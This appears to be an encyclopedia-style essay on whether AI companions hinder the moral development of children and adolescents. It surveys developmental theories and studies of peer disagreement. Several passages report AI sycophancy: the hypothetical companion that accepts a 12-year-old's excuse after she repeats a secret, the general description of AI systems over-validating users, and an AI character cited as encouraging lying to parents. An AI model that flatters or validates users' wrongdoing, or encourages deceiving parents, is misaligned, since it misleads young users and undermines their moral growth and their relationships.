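# AI companions and the moral development of children and adolescents

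## The argument that AI companions could hinder moral development

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for an ongoing social relationship, such as a friendship or romance, or as a confidant. Many users are children and teenagers. Public debate has centred on acute dangers such as sexual content and the encouragement of self-harm. Another concern is that companions could gradually hinder moral development, the growth of moral judgement, emotion and conduct from early childhood to adulthood. Developmental psychologists since Jean Piaget have held that children come to understand fairness and obligation partly by quarrelling with other children and making up. Companions rarely quarrel with their users, so a young person who confides in one may miss some chances to learn this way.

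Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, base the general argument on friction, by which they mean difficulty on the way to a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. In a relationship, friction is anything that resists one's wishes, such as disagreement, refusal, waiting, consequences or another person's needs. Friends provide plenty of it, but in their account AI companions provide almost none. They propose an inverted U, in which moderate friction helps and too much overwhelms. Their evidence comes mostly from research on effort and learning, which they apply to friendship largely by analogy. In a tip sheet from the nonprofit Children and Screens, Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, extends the concern to morality, warning that because AI has no needs or preferences, using it may make young people more egocentric, "to the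 detriment of their moral character".

### What counts as an AI companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains a workable legal definition of a "companion chatbot": an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm. It also excludes stand-alone voice assistants that sustain no relationship and are unlikely to stir emotion in the user.

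Companion apps fit the definition most obviously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as examples in *SB 1119* (2026), its analysis of a follow-up bill. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, Firmino and Vosloo (2025) write that users of such apps can pick a face and a temperament, shy or talkative, and that the app recalls personal details and can start contact itself with a text, a voice note or a "selfie".

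General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are less forward than companion apps and are marketed for a wide range of tasks. But they write in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats, so the Assembly committee counts them as possible companions. They may matter more for younger users now that Character.AI has announced a ban on under-18s.

*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, with an AI-enabled stuffed animal. The children named it Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed among the other toys and came back to it all day. Children have always done this with stuffed animals, but Gremmy answered, and days later one child mentioned something it had taught her. A toy that remembers its owner from day to day seems to fall outside the California exception for voice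 assistants, because it sustains a relationship.

The statute defines a companion by what the system can do, but how a child uses it matters more for development. The same chatbot is a companion to a pupil who tells it about her day every evening, but not to a classmate who only asks it for help with fractions.

### What moral development covers

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most definitions of morality include concerns with how people ought to treat each other, and the reasoning, judgements, emotions and actions that reflect those concerns. Three- and four-year-olds already typically say that hitting would be wrong even if an adult had allowed it. Some aspects of morality keep changing through adolescence and beyond, as young people learn to weigh competing considerations and to see unfairness in institutions as well as in playmates.

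Moral judgement, emotion and conduct don't always match, so a test of one is a poor guide to the others. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children aged 3 to 8 at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. Some could put any number in an envelope for another child, while others only said how many they ought to give. At every age, children said they should give about half. Of those who could actually give stickers away, the 3- and 4-year-olds gave half a sticker on average, the 5- and 6-year-olds just over one, and the 7- and 8-year-olds close to two. Among the youngest, 70% gave less than they said another child should give, against 58% of the middle group and 24% of the oldest. The youngest group in that comparison had only about a dozen children, but the age trend is clear. The younger children knew the rule but gave it little weight. Weak willpower doesn't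 seem to explain this, because other young children who were asked to predict what they would give correctly said they would favour themselves.

Children's moral emotions also lag behind their moral judgement. For *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, van Dijk, Poorthuis and Malti (2017) interviewed 283 Dutch children aged 4 to 9 about hypothetical wrongs. The children called the wrongs "not okay" in 99% of responses, but in 42% they expected to feel good after committing them. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer pattern. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a 2024 systematic review, reports that children typically begin at six or seven to expect wrongdoers to feel bad. It also cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies, with more than 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, that linked expectations about how wrongdoers feel to antisocial behaviour. *The Role of Social Value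 Orientation in Chinese Adolescents' Moral Emotion Attribution* cites evidence that the happy victimizer pattern is not confined to childhood.

If a study found that heavy users of AI companions reasoned well about moral dilemmas, it would still not show how they feel or what they do after hurting someone.

### A secret repeated

Suppose a 12-year-old girl repeats her closest friend's secret to one other girl. By the end of the week, the friend has found out and stopped speaking to her.

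Suppose she goes up to the friend at school and says she only told one person. The friend answers that it wasn't hers to tell, and that two people have already asked about it in front of everyone, which the girl hadn't known. When the girl says sorry, the friend says she is only sorry because it came out, then walks off and doesn't answer her messages for several days. If the friendship recovers, it will be because the girl does something the friend accepts as enough, such as admitting to the other girl that she shouldn't have told her and asking her to let it drop. Psychologists call such steps repair. Repair may fail, though, if the friend turns the class against her, or if the girl decides that the friend is making a fuss about nothing and learns very little. If she does learn something, it will be because her friend rejected her excuse and told her about a harm she hadn't pictured.

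Now suppose she spends the evening talking to an AI companion instead. She starts with the silent treatment, because that is the part that hurts. Within seconds, the companion replies kindly that she meant no harm and that a real friend would give her the chance to explain. She types that she told only one person, and the companion accepts this. She feels better, which is worth something because she was miserable. But the conversation includes only as much of the friend's side as the girl tells. She can also close the app whenever she likes, and the companion will be just as welcoming tomorrow.

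Her behaviour in the morning matters more than anything in the chat. She might have calmed down enough to apologise properly, or she might put the apology off or go to school expecting her friend to be as soothing as the app was. The girl is fictional, but her behaviour is plausible. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an article by the psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues, who heard from teenagers about young people seeking a chatbot's validation after arguments with partners. A companion could also have asked the girl how her friend must feel.

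### The argument in five premises

The worry can be set out as five claims:

1. Disagreement with peers contributes to moral understanding.
2. AI companions lack what makes that disagreement instructive.
3. Enough young people use companions in the relevant role, as a place to take personal troubles.
4. That use replaces disagreement with peers, or changes how young people approach it.
5. Nothing else in their lives makes up the loss.

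If all five premises are true, companions hinder the moral development of the young people concerned. People who raise this worry seldom defend all five. Zohar and colleagues, for example, argue that companions lack corrective feedback and that their ease may crowd out friendships, but they don't ask whether anything else would compensate. Such gaps matter because the argument needs every premise. If each had an 80% chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). They aren't independent, so the figure only illustrates that premises can each be plausible without being likely to all be true.

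The conclusion could also be true for reasons that don't depend on the five premises, such as AI companions setting a bad example. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of parents' and experts' views, one participant objected to an AI character that had encouraged lying to parents.

A peer is a child of roughly equal age and standing who has no authority over the other. A teacher can order a 12-year-old to apologise, but her friend can only decline to forgive her. To show that disagreements with peers teach children something, researchers need experiments in which some children argue with equals while others think alone or talk with an adult. They should then measure the children's moral judgement and preferably their conduct. Observing that considerate children handle quarrels well isn't enough, since they may have been considerate already. The number of quarrels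 also matters. If a few serious quarrels a year teach most of what quarrels can teach, a girl who takes every third one to a chatbot loses little.

AI companions may hinder moral development because they disagree with children too little. Many AI systems tend to agree with, flatter or validate their users more than is warranted, a tendency known as sycophancy. Researchers can measure it by describing misdeeds to a companion and reading the replies, and developers can try to train it away. Shah and Murphy-Reuter point to a deeper lack. They note that a conversational agent may well disagree with a child, but it has no needs of its own, never has to be comforted and cannot have hurt feelings. If that is what counts, a child who argued with a companion all evening would still not have wronged anyone. Transcripts can't settle whether it is what counts. That would take a theory of why children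 learn from quarrels, and experiments that compare the effect of the same objection from a peer and from a machine.

Surveys could measure how many children confide in AI chatbots if they separated homework help from personal problems, and one-time use from regular use. Children and Screens cites a finding that 20% of preteens use AI chatbots, which makes the example of the 12-year-old's evening plausible but doesn't show how many preteens confide in a chatbot.

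Ha and colleagues call the first half of this premise "relational displacement", in which adolescents substitute AI for conversations with people, as when the girl never approaches her friend. They call the second half "maladaptive relational learning", in which adolescents develop unrealistic expectations, as when she does approach her friend and is indignant not to be reassured. Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* shared the second fear, and the study describes conflict-free companionship as a "false blueprint for relationships". To test for these effects, researchers have to estimate how many conversations would have taken place without AI and observe how young people behave in later quarrels. A single survey can't establish either effect, because loneliness may lead teenagers to use companions rather than result from using them. Ha's team is recruiting 300 adolescents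 and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use data from the teenagers' phones.

Some observational evidence comes from classrooms. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) found reports that students working with AI peers felt less social cohesion, and that children directed fewer questions to classmates and more to the AI. However, group work differs considerably from friendship, and the Assembly committee quotes researchers who find that companions often complement users' human relationships without replacing them.

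**No compensation.** The last premise is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something is absent. Even if the girl avoids this quarrel, she still spends her school days among other children. She may have a brother who takes her things, or a mother who asks why the friend hasn't been round lately. Good evidence would compare heavy users with otherwise similar children over years, measuring their moral judgement, emotion and conduct. Such evidence is unlikely to arrive soon. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that when the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy and research documents on children and AI, only about 5% explored effects on relationship formation and attachment.

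### Which children, at which ages

The argument could hold for some young people and not others. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper from 2026, makes the risk conditional on long-term, exclusive reliance and on the way companies currently design companions. A teenager who complains to a chatbot on the bus and then calls her friend is not relying on it exclusively or over the long term.

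The premises are not all strongest at the same age. In *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, Grindal (2026) thinks the danger is greatest for the youngest. Most children under five, he writes, assume that others see and feel as they do, and a few minutes of sharing toys teaches them otherwise. They also readily attribute feelings to a machine with eyes and ears, whereas most teenagers treat companions as tools and prefer their human friends. His article is an opinion piece about products that are only beginning to reach preschoolers, so premise 3 is weakest at the age where he thinks the first two are strongest. Zohar and colleagues worry more about adolescents, who are still learning to form friendships and romantic relationships, than about an isolated 85-year-old widow, for whom the loss of corrective feedback matters less.

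The argument is harder to make for isolated children. If the 12-year-old had no friends, an evening with a companion would not take the place of a quarrel with one, and Ha and colleagues accept that AI can help teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+ and have little other support. Yet loneliness also pushes people to seek company, as Zohar and colleagues point out, and a companion that relieves it may weaken that motivation. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist quoted by Children and Screens, says that his young patients with poor social skills often become absorbed in AI and then struggle to carry those skills back to people. His patients may not be representative, because children who used a companion to get through a bad month and then made a friend would have little reason to see him.

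## How quarrels between equals might teach morality

Piaget gave the first premise its classic form in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), which draws on interviews with Swiss children about games, lies, punishment and fairness. Later psychologists have rejected much of the book, but many have kept some version of its central idea, that children work out what they owe each other by dealing with people who can't order them about.

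### Piaget's two moralities

Piaget started with marbles because boys learned the game from other boys, with hardly any help from adults. He asked them to teach him how to play, then asked where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Some of the younger boys told him that the rules had always existed, that God or their father had made them, and that nobody could change them. Older boys, from about ten, thought players could change a rule if everyone agreed. Yet the boys who thought the rules sacred followed them much less carefully than those who thought them a matter of agreement.

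Piaget concluded that children have two moralities. In the first, which he called heteronomous, the rules come from someone else. It rests on one-sided respect, in which the child looks up to the adult and so treats whatever the adult commands as a duty. The second, autonomous morality, rests on mutual respect and grows out of cooperation between equals. He didn't consider them strict stages. They overlap, and he saw traces of both in adults.

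In Piaget's account, children hardly separate moral rules from facts of nature until the age of 7 or 8. They think the sun isn't allowed out at night, much as they aren't allowed out of bed. They give little weight to intentions, so they think a child who says something false by mistake has lied and deserves punishment. They also think whatever the adult says is fair. Between about 8 and 11, equality comes to matter more than obedience. Children of 6 and 7 told Piaget that hitting back was naughty, though they did it all the time, while ten-year-olds thought it only fair. From 11 or 12, children start to allow for circumstances, for example by going easier on younger players. By then reciprocity can also lead beyond tit for tat. One ten-year-old said he preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge.

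Piaget thought that children could not learn fairness from an adult's word. A small girl obeys her father because he is her father. If he tells her to split a cake evenly, she thinks that is fair, and if he tells her to give it all to her brother, she is likely to think that fair too. (She may object if he breaks his own rules, say by punishing her for something she didn't do.) Obedience gives her no way to tell a fair order from an unfair one. Piaget saw fairness as an arrangement that people accept freely, and nobody can be ordered to accept something freely. He held that adult authority weakens a child's sense of justice even when the adult is just. When two children have one cake and no adult is there, neither can dictate the split, so each has to find a division that the other will put up with.

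This is a stronger argument against commands than against adults. Piaget grants that a parent who practises give and take with a child has an enormous influence, and that adults can sometimes discuss things with children on an equal footing. He thought most parents did neither, but his evidence was thin. He admits that nobody had studied the matter systematically, and relies on novels, a memoir and what he had seen of families on Sunday evening trains. If he judged parents too harshly, they could help children learn some of what he thought children learned from peers.

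Quarrels also take up surprisingly little of his account. He writes that children dimly sense the balance between themselves and others "on the occasion of every quarrel and every peace-making", but he says much more about games, shared rules and discussion. A child who plays with others every lunchtime and seldom quarrels still gets most of what he thought important.

By the late 1960s there was enough research to check some of this. *Moral Development*, an encyclopedia article by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, reports that three of Piaget's age trends held up in a range of cultures. Older children pay more attention to intentions, recognise that people can disagree about right and wrong, and stop treating punishment as proof that an act was bad. But reverence for adults didn't seem to explain how the younger children thought. In one study, most four-year-olds said that a boy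 who had carefully watched his baby brother was bad because his mother spanked him when she came home. Kohlberg took this as a practical concern with consequences. He also reported that taking part in peer groups did not seem to speed up development along the lines Piaget had described, which is a problem for the first premise.

### Kohlberg's better arguments

Kohlberg also gave peers a role in moral development, but a different one. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, so he breaks into the druggist's shop to steal it. Kohlberg cared less about whether people approved of the theft than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. At stage 1, people reason about punishment, and at stage 2 about getting what they need and returning favours. At stage 3 they reason about the approval of others, and at stage 4 about authority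 and social order. At stages 5 and 6 they appeal to contracts, rights and principles of justice. He held that everyone moves through the stages in this order, though people can stop at any point.

Children advance to a higher stage of moral reasoning partly because they meet problems their present reasoning can't resolve. Kohlberg (1971), in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, recalls his six-year-old son saying that only fear of the police keeps people from stealing. Kohlberg explained that most people think stealing is wrong and wouldn't want others to take their things, but the boy said he just didn't see it. To help pupils advance, Kohlberg first gave them a dilemma that their principles couldn't resolve, then had them argue about it with classmates who reasoned one stage higher. He chose one stage because children can often understand reasoning slightly above their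 own, and tend to prefer it when they do, but can't follow anything much higher. In his trials, 35% of pupils moved up a stage in four months, against 5% of the control groups, but the teacher also supported the more advanced side, so the gains can't be credited to the classmates alone.

Kohlberg (1976), in *Psychoanalytic and Cognitive-Developmental Approaches to Moral Education*, adds that the problems should be genuine but resolvable. This fits the inverted U Zohar and colleagues propose for friction. A quarrel a child cannot settle may only teach her to avoid quarrels.

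Kohlberg's other ingredient is role-taking, or seeing oneself and the situation from other people's positions. Children get chances to do this with peers, at home and in institutions such as school, and he thought all of these helped in much the same way. In his American sample, popular children reasoned at clearly higher stages than children whom no classmate chose. But the popular children may have been popular because they were already considerate, so the gap is weak evidence that peers improved their reasoning. Kohlberg suspected that part of it began at home, in families that shared decisions with their children and pointed out how the children's actions affected others.

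Piaget's account of how quarrels teach morality requires two children with equal power, while Kohlberg's requires one to reason better than the other. In Kohlberg's account, a stage 4 child understands a stage 3 child's arguments and rejects them, so only the less advanced child stands to gain much from the exchange. Two friends at the same stage could quarrel for years without either hearing a better argument, although the quarrels might still leave them dissatisfied with their own reasoning. Peers are useful in this theory but replaceable, because an older sister or a good teacher could also supply better arguments. Kohlberg thought that even reading Plato could stimulate moral development in a high school student.

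### Social domain theory and the victim's protest

Elliot Turiel and his collaborators dispute Piaget's starting point. They argue that even young children don't confuse what is right with whatever adults command, because children think differently about different kinds of social issues. This approach is known as social domain theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* lists Melanie Killen, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana as Turiel's most notable collaborators. Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelly describe three domains. The moral domain covers harm, rights and fair shares, and the societal domain covers customs such as forms of address. The psychological domain covers whatever people regard as their own business, which for a child might include her choice of friends.

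Young children think hitting is wrong even when an adult permits it, which is hard to reconcile with Piaget's first period. Smetana and Ball (2017) found that children made such judgements whether the wrong involved friends, acquaintances or bullies, mostly because someone was hurt or treated unfairly.

Rottman and Young (2011) explain in *Mechanisms of Moral Development* that this theory shares with Piaget and Kohlberg the view that children build moral distinctions by actively reasoning about their social experience. Suppose a three-year-old pulls a shovel out of another child's hand, and the other child cries and grabs for it. The first child can connect the crying with what she did without anyone citing a rule. If she eats her snack before snack time, no one is hurt, and she learns that she did something wrong only from the teacher's reaction. Nucci and Turiel saw this pattern when they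 observed preschoolers in the 1970s. Children objected to being hit or having a toy taken, but mostly left it to adults to respond to breaches of school custom.

Children learn this lesson in the first few seconds of a quarrel, before any argument begins, from someone who is hurt and shows it. That person doesn't have to be an equal, since a baby brother can protest too. Peers probably matter because young children often hurt each other and don't hide the hurt, whereas a parent may laugh off a kick.

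Under this theory, peer conflict matters less for teaching basic rules at school age, because most children have learned them by then. The 12-year-old in the earlier example knew that she shouldn't repeat a secret, but she hadn't pictured two classmates asking her friend about it in front of everyone, because she wasn't there when it happened. Older children may need other people's protests mainly when the harm is out of sight, as it was here, or when a duty to one person conflicts with a duty to another.

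### The steps of a useful quarrel

Taken together, these theories suggest a sequence, though none of the authors sets it out in quite this form:

1. A claim meets resistance. The girl says that she only told one person, and her friend doesn't accept this as an excuse.
2. The child has to give reasons. The girl must say why telling one person should count for less, and she may notice that she has no good answer.
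3. She has to reckon with the other's view. Her friend's humiliation is now part of the problem, whether or not the girl thinks it reasonable.
4. They reach a settlement. The girl offers something, such as asking the third girl to keep quiet, and her friend decides whether it is enough.
5. The friendship survives or it doesn't, and the girl learns what the wrong cost her.

The first step needs only an opponent who refuses to accept an excuse, and a mother, a referee or a little brother can all do that. The second step, giving reasons, needs an opponent who will listen to them and won't use authority to end the argument. Equals suit this step because neither has authority over the other, but a patient teacher can manage it too. The third step needs an opponent with their own point of view. On the social domain account, it helps if the opponent is the person the child has hurt, whatever that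 person's age.

If Piaget is right, equality becomes essential at the fourth step. When a mother dictates how a quarrel ends, the girl learns to obey her, and when a bigger child forces a smaller one to "agree", both learn who is stronger. Children learn what two people can freely accept only when either side can refuse the settlement.

The last step requires an equal who matters to the girl and is free to leave. Her brother is stuck with her, and her mother will almost certainly forgive her, but her friend may not. A stranger of the same age in an online game is also her equal, but he can't provide this step because she loses nothing if he leaves.

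Nobody knows how much of the learning happens at each step, so it is unclear what could replace a quarrel with a peer. If most of the learning comes from having to find reasons, many substitutes would work, possibly including an AI that asked the right questions. If it comes from the settlement and the risk of losing the friend, very little could replace a peer. Quarrels can also teach the wrong thing. A girl who goes through all five steps but wins back her friend by threatening to reveal a second secret learns that threats work.

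### Parents who explain harm

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman gave parents the leading role. He studied induction, in which a parent responds to a misdeed by pointing out how the victim feels and that the child caused it, as in "He's crying because you knocked down his tower." The child already feels some of the victim's distress through empathy, and this turns into guilt once she understands that she is responsible for it. After many such episodes, she begins to feel guilty without a parent's prompting, and eventually the thought of the harm may be enough to stop her.

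Hoffman's account has an advantage over Piaget's, because children in the middle of a quarrel are often too angry, and too sure that the other one started it, to learn from it. A parent can make them stop and explain what neither is willing to hear from the other. Piaget's argument about commands doesn't really apply here, since the parent is giving reasons. In the 1960s, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that 12- and 13-year-olds whose parents favoured induction tended to show more guilt over wrongdoing and more consideration for others, while those whose parents relied on force and threats tended to show less. The study was correlational, and considerate children may be easier to reason with. But the finding fits Kohlberg's suspicion that some of popular children's advantage started at home.

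Peers are less important as teachers in Hoffman's theory, but they still matter as people a child can wrong. Parents can explain a harm only if it happened and they hear about it. If children quarreled less, or told someone else about their quarrels, parents would have fewer chances to ask how the other child felt.

### Learning by watching

Albert Bandura, the best-known advocate of social learning theory, thought that children learn conduct largely by watching other people and noticing what happens to them. In 1963 he and Frederick McDonald challenged Piaget's theory directly. They gave children aged 5 to 11 pairs of stories like Piaget's, in which one child does a lot of damage by accident and another does a little while misbehaving. The children then heard adults judge such stories by the opposite standard to their own. Many switched, some of them from judging by intention to judging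 by damage, which Piaget considered less mature, and they largely kept to the new standard when tested without the adult. It is hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or were giving the answer they thought the adults wanted. Still, a few minutes of example had changed their judgements, a shift that Piaget's theory said should take years of dealing with other children.

Some older evidence also fits Bandura's view. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat when they thought no one would find out. Kohlberg reports that whether a child cheated in one situation was a poor predictor of whether they would cheat in another. Cheating was much more common in some classrooms than in others that looked just like them, and what children knew about right and wrong had little to do with what they did. If children's conduct depends this much on the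 example of those around them, better reasoning may not change it much. Kohlberg replied that reasoning matters more at the highest stages. He reported that in one experiment only 11% of college students who reasoned from principles cheated, compared with 42% of the rest. But few children reason at those stages, so his reply has little bearing on 12-year-olds.

From this point of view, children learn from a quarrel as they do from any other behavior they observe, and what they learn depends on who gets their way and how. Children who saw less shouting might well learn to shout less.

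### Evaluation before argument

Research with babies raises another challenge. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, who also co-wrote *Against frictionless AI*, showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden figure trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, nearly all the babies reached for the helper. If babies who have never argued with anyone already prefer those who help, moral evaluation can't begin with quarrels.

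The finding is now in doubt. In 2024 ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories, published a replication with more than 500 infants, and about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. The replication used filmed scenes instead of the original's live show, which might account for the different result. But anyone who relies on the original finding now has to explain why such a large study did not reproduce it.

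Piaget could have accepted the original result anyway, because a baby who likes helpers still has to learn what to do after failing to help. He noted that babies of 8 to 12 months become furious when someone gives their toy to another child, and that one-year-olds hand over toys unprompted. He thought such reactions were necessary for a sense of justice but not sufficient, because on their own they only make children switch unpredictably between selfishness and sympathy.

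### Feelings first

Jonathan Haidt raised a deeper objection in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that moral judgements mostly come from quick, emotional intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards, as a lawyer builds a case for a client. He had asked people about stories, including one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. Many people call this wrong even though they can't name anyone it harms. If this is how judgement works in general, the girl who says that she only told one person isn't reasoning towards the truth, and her friend's counter-arguments may only make her better at defending what she already believes. Kohlberg's theory is the most vulnerable to this objection because its stages classify the reasons people give.

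Haidt still thinks talk can change our intuitions. Other people often do this by making us feel a situation from another side, and they do it more easily than we do it for ourselves. The friend's face when she says that people have been asking about it might have more effect than anything in her argument. Haidt also gives peers a large role in moral growth, because he thinks children absorb the moral feelings of the groups they belong to. On this view, peers matter because a child belongs to their group and shares its loyalties and embarrassments, whether or not they quarrel.

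### If children quarrelled less

The accounts differ on what would happen if peer conflict declined and when the decline would matter. Some of the entries below are inferences, because few of these authors asked this exact question.

| Account | Likely effect of fewer peer conflicts | When peers matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Piaget | A slower move from obedience to fairness by consent, unless games and other cooperation continue | About 7 to 12 |
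| Kohlberg | Slower progress through the stages, less so if family and school supply arguments | Late childhood and adolescence |
| Social domain theory | Basic rules survive, but children may overlook less obvious harms | Preschool for basic rules, later for complicated cases |
| Hoffman | Little change if parents still hear about harms and explain them | From school age, after parents have laid the groundwork |
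| Bandura | Depends on what children watch instead, and could be an improvement | Whenever peers are the main models, often in adolescence |
| Early-appearing evaluation | No change in the basic preference for helpers | No particular age |
| Haidt | Little change if children still spend time in groups | About 9 to 15 |

Piaget, the theorist people most often cite on the value of quarrels, offers limited support for worrying about teenagers, because in his account a child has mostly moved from obedience to fairness by age 12. He would have more reason to worry about an eight-year-old who preferred a talking toy to the playground. Kohlberg and Haidt both give more weight to adolescence, but Kohlberg thinks that others can supply the arguments, and Haidt doubts that arguments have much effect.

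One way to decide between the accounts would be to keep an objection the same and vary who makes it. If Piaget is right, a child who has told someone's secret should learn more from hearing "that wasn't yours to tell" from a friend than from a teacher. Kohlberg would expect the reasoning behind the objection to matter more than the speaker's age. A social domain theorist would expect the objection to count most when it comes from the person whose secret it was. If Bandura is right, a child could learn as much by watching two other children have the quarrel and seeing how it ends.

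## The evidence that peer disagreement improves moral reasoning

Children clearly disagree with one another a lot. Several experiments suggest that reasoned disagreement makes them better at thinking about right and wrong, though this is harder to show than how often they disagree. Evidence that it makes them behave better is limited, and some kinds of peer contact make behaviour worse.

### How often children quarrel

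In the 1980s the psychologists Dale Hay and Carolyn Shantz each reviewed observations of young children and found that they typically had several disputes an hour, most lasting less than a minute. American teenagers told Brett Laursen, who studies adolescent relationships, that they had about seven disagreements a day, more with their mothers than with anyone else. In *Age and Gender Differences in Peer Conflict* (2006), a study of 120 pupils, eighth-graders tended to report more conflict than fourth-graders but preferred to settle it more cooperatively.

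People often handle quarrels differently from how they say they would. In 2001, Laursen and two colleagues pooled studies of how peers resolve conflicts and found more negotiation in answers about imaginary disputes than in real ones. Young children often settled real disputes by coercion, and negotiation became more common with age.

A child could take a few disagreements to a chatbot every week and still have dozens with other children. But many childhood disagreements end when someone grabs the toy or walks off, which gives children little practice in giving reasons. The argument about AI companions therefore depends more on how many disagreements lead children to explain themselves to each other than on the total number, though disagreements of that kind are much harder to count.

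### What counts as reasoning together

Researchers rarely get to observe children starting a moral discussion. Broughton (1982), in *Cognitive Interaction and the Development of Sociality*, pointed out that this difficulty had pushed researchers towards staged discussions between two people. Berkowitz, in *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development*, describes six years spent searching thousands of pages of transcripts for what distinguished the discussions that led to moral growth. In 1983 he and John Gibbs compared pairs of adults whose moral reasoning advanced after a discussion with pairs whose reasoning stayed the same. The pairs who advanced had questioned, extended or rebutted each other's reasoning, which psychologists call transactive discussion.

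In *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, Kruger (1992) used a version of their coding scheme adapted for children. Suppose two nine-year-olds, Ada and Beth, have to decide how a class should share the money from a cake sale. Ada says that everyone should get the same. This gets no code, because she hasn't yet engaged with anyone's reasoning. Beth objects that Tom, who never turned up, would then get as much as the girl who baked all the cakes. A coder would count this as a transactive statement about the partner's idea, because Beth has found a problem with Ada's proposal. Ada asks why baking should matter more than selling, which is a transactive question. Beth answers that without the cakes there would have been nothing to sell. This is a transactive response, which the scheme treats as passive because Ada prompted it.

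Ada might then suggest paying the baker back for her ingredients and sharing the rest equally. This is another transactive statement, even though the girls no longer disagree. If Beth had only said "that's stupid", coders would probably not have coded it. They count engagement with someone else's reasons, and disagreement is just one form of it.

The same rules would capture only part of the quarrel over the 12-year-old's secret. Her friend's reply that it wasn't hers to tell would count, but the days of silence wouldn't. In staged discussions, nobody has wronged anybody and the friendship isn't at risk. Researchers can use them to test whether exchanging reasons helps, but not to test Piaget's idea that children learn from reaching a settlement that either could refuse.

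### A friend or a mother

Piaget expected children to reason more freely with each other than with adults. *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults* (Kruger and Tomasello, 1986) tested this by pairing 48 girls aged 7 or 11 with either another girl or their mother. A higher proportion of the girls' remarks were transactive when they talked to another girl. Children as young as four also oppose their partner's views and explicitly justify their own more often with peers than with their mothers.

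Kruger then asked whether this difference affected what children learned. She recruited 48 girls aged 7 to 10 from Girl Scout troops around Atlanta. Each girl named a friend and had a mother willing to take part, and Kruger randomly assigned her to talk with one of them. The pair discussed two dilemmas about fair shares at the girl's home, with instructions to keep going until they agreed. Kruger interviewed each girl alone about similar dilemmas before and after the discussion.

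She scored the interviews on a scale of reasoning about fairness, with ten points per level. The average score rose from 32.8 to 35.3 for girls who talked to a friend, and from 32.0 to 32.5 for girls who talked to their mother. The final gap of 2.9 points is a little over a quarter of a level, or about 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a medium effect. But part of the gap was there before the discussions, and with 24 girls in each group, the result is only just statistically significant by the usual test. It also comes from one session, with the second interview straight afterwards.

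In the discussions, girls volunteered comments on their partner's ideas in about 12% of their turns with a friend, compared with 3% with their mother. Mothers asked a lot of questions, and their daughters answered them. Kruger concluded that friends helped because they left each other free to reason actively.

Her correlations only partly support this. Among girls paired with friends, those who commented more on their friend's ideas did no better afterwards (the correlation was -0.05), but those who asked their friend more questions tended to score higher (0.35). Among girls paired with their mothers, however, scores tended to be higher when the two commented freely on each other's ideas (0.60, or 0.44 after adjusting for the girls' starting scores). Kruger defined these styles of discussion after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be replicated. But it suggests that a mother can do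 much of what a friend does if her daughter feels able to argue with her, a possibility Piaget had allowed for.

The recording may also have exaggerated the difference. As Kruger acknowledges, mothers and daughters might react differently to being observed, and adults often feel they should guide children through a moral problem. A mother who is being recorded may act more like a teacher than she does in ordinary conversation.

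### Disagreement or encouragement

Li and Tomasello (2022), in *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, tried to separate the effect of disagreement from the rest of a discussion. Over Zoom, they told 129 children aged 4 to 5½ stories in which the children had to share something out. In one, a girl with no musical instruments at home and a girl with many both wanted to play with some. Children of this age tend to insist on equal shares whatever the circumstances. After each decision, a hedgehog puppet either agreed or disagreed, and either asked the child for a reason or didn't. The puppet then left, and the children judged new stories about cookies and punishments.

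Children took account of who deserved more in 45% of their later decisions if their puppet had disagreed with them without asking for a reason, and in 24% if it had simply agreed. Asking for reasons helped while the puppet was there but had no clear effect afterwards. Disagreeing and asking for reasons together had no clear effect afterwards either, possibly because both at once were too much for four-year-olds. When the researchers counted only decisions that the child could also back up with a good reason, the gap narrowed to 33% against 19%, a difference that could be due to chance.

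Some of the improvement may simply be copying. When a child proposed equal shares, the disagreeing puppet suggested giving more to whoever deserved it, so these children kept hearing the better answer, and Bandura would expect them to copy it. Copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because children who got disagreement along with a request for reasons heard the same suggestions and improved less. In an article carried by Medical Xpress (2022), Li says that disagreeing with children won't necessarily make them more honest or generous, and might not affect how they think about leaving others out.

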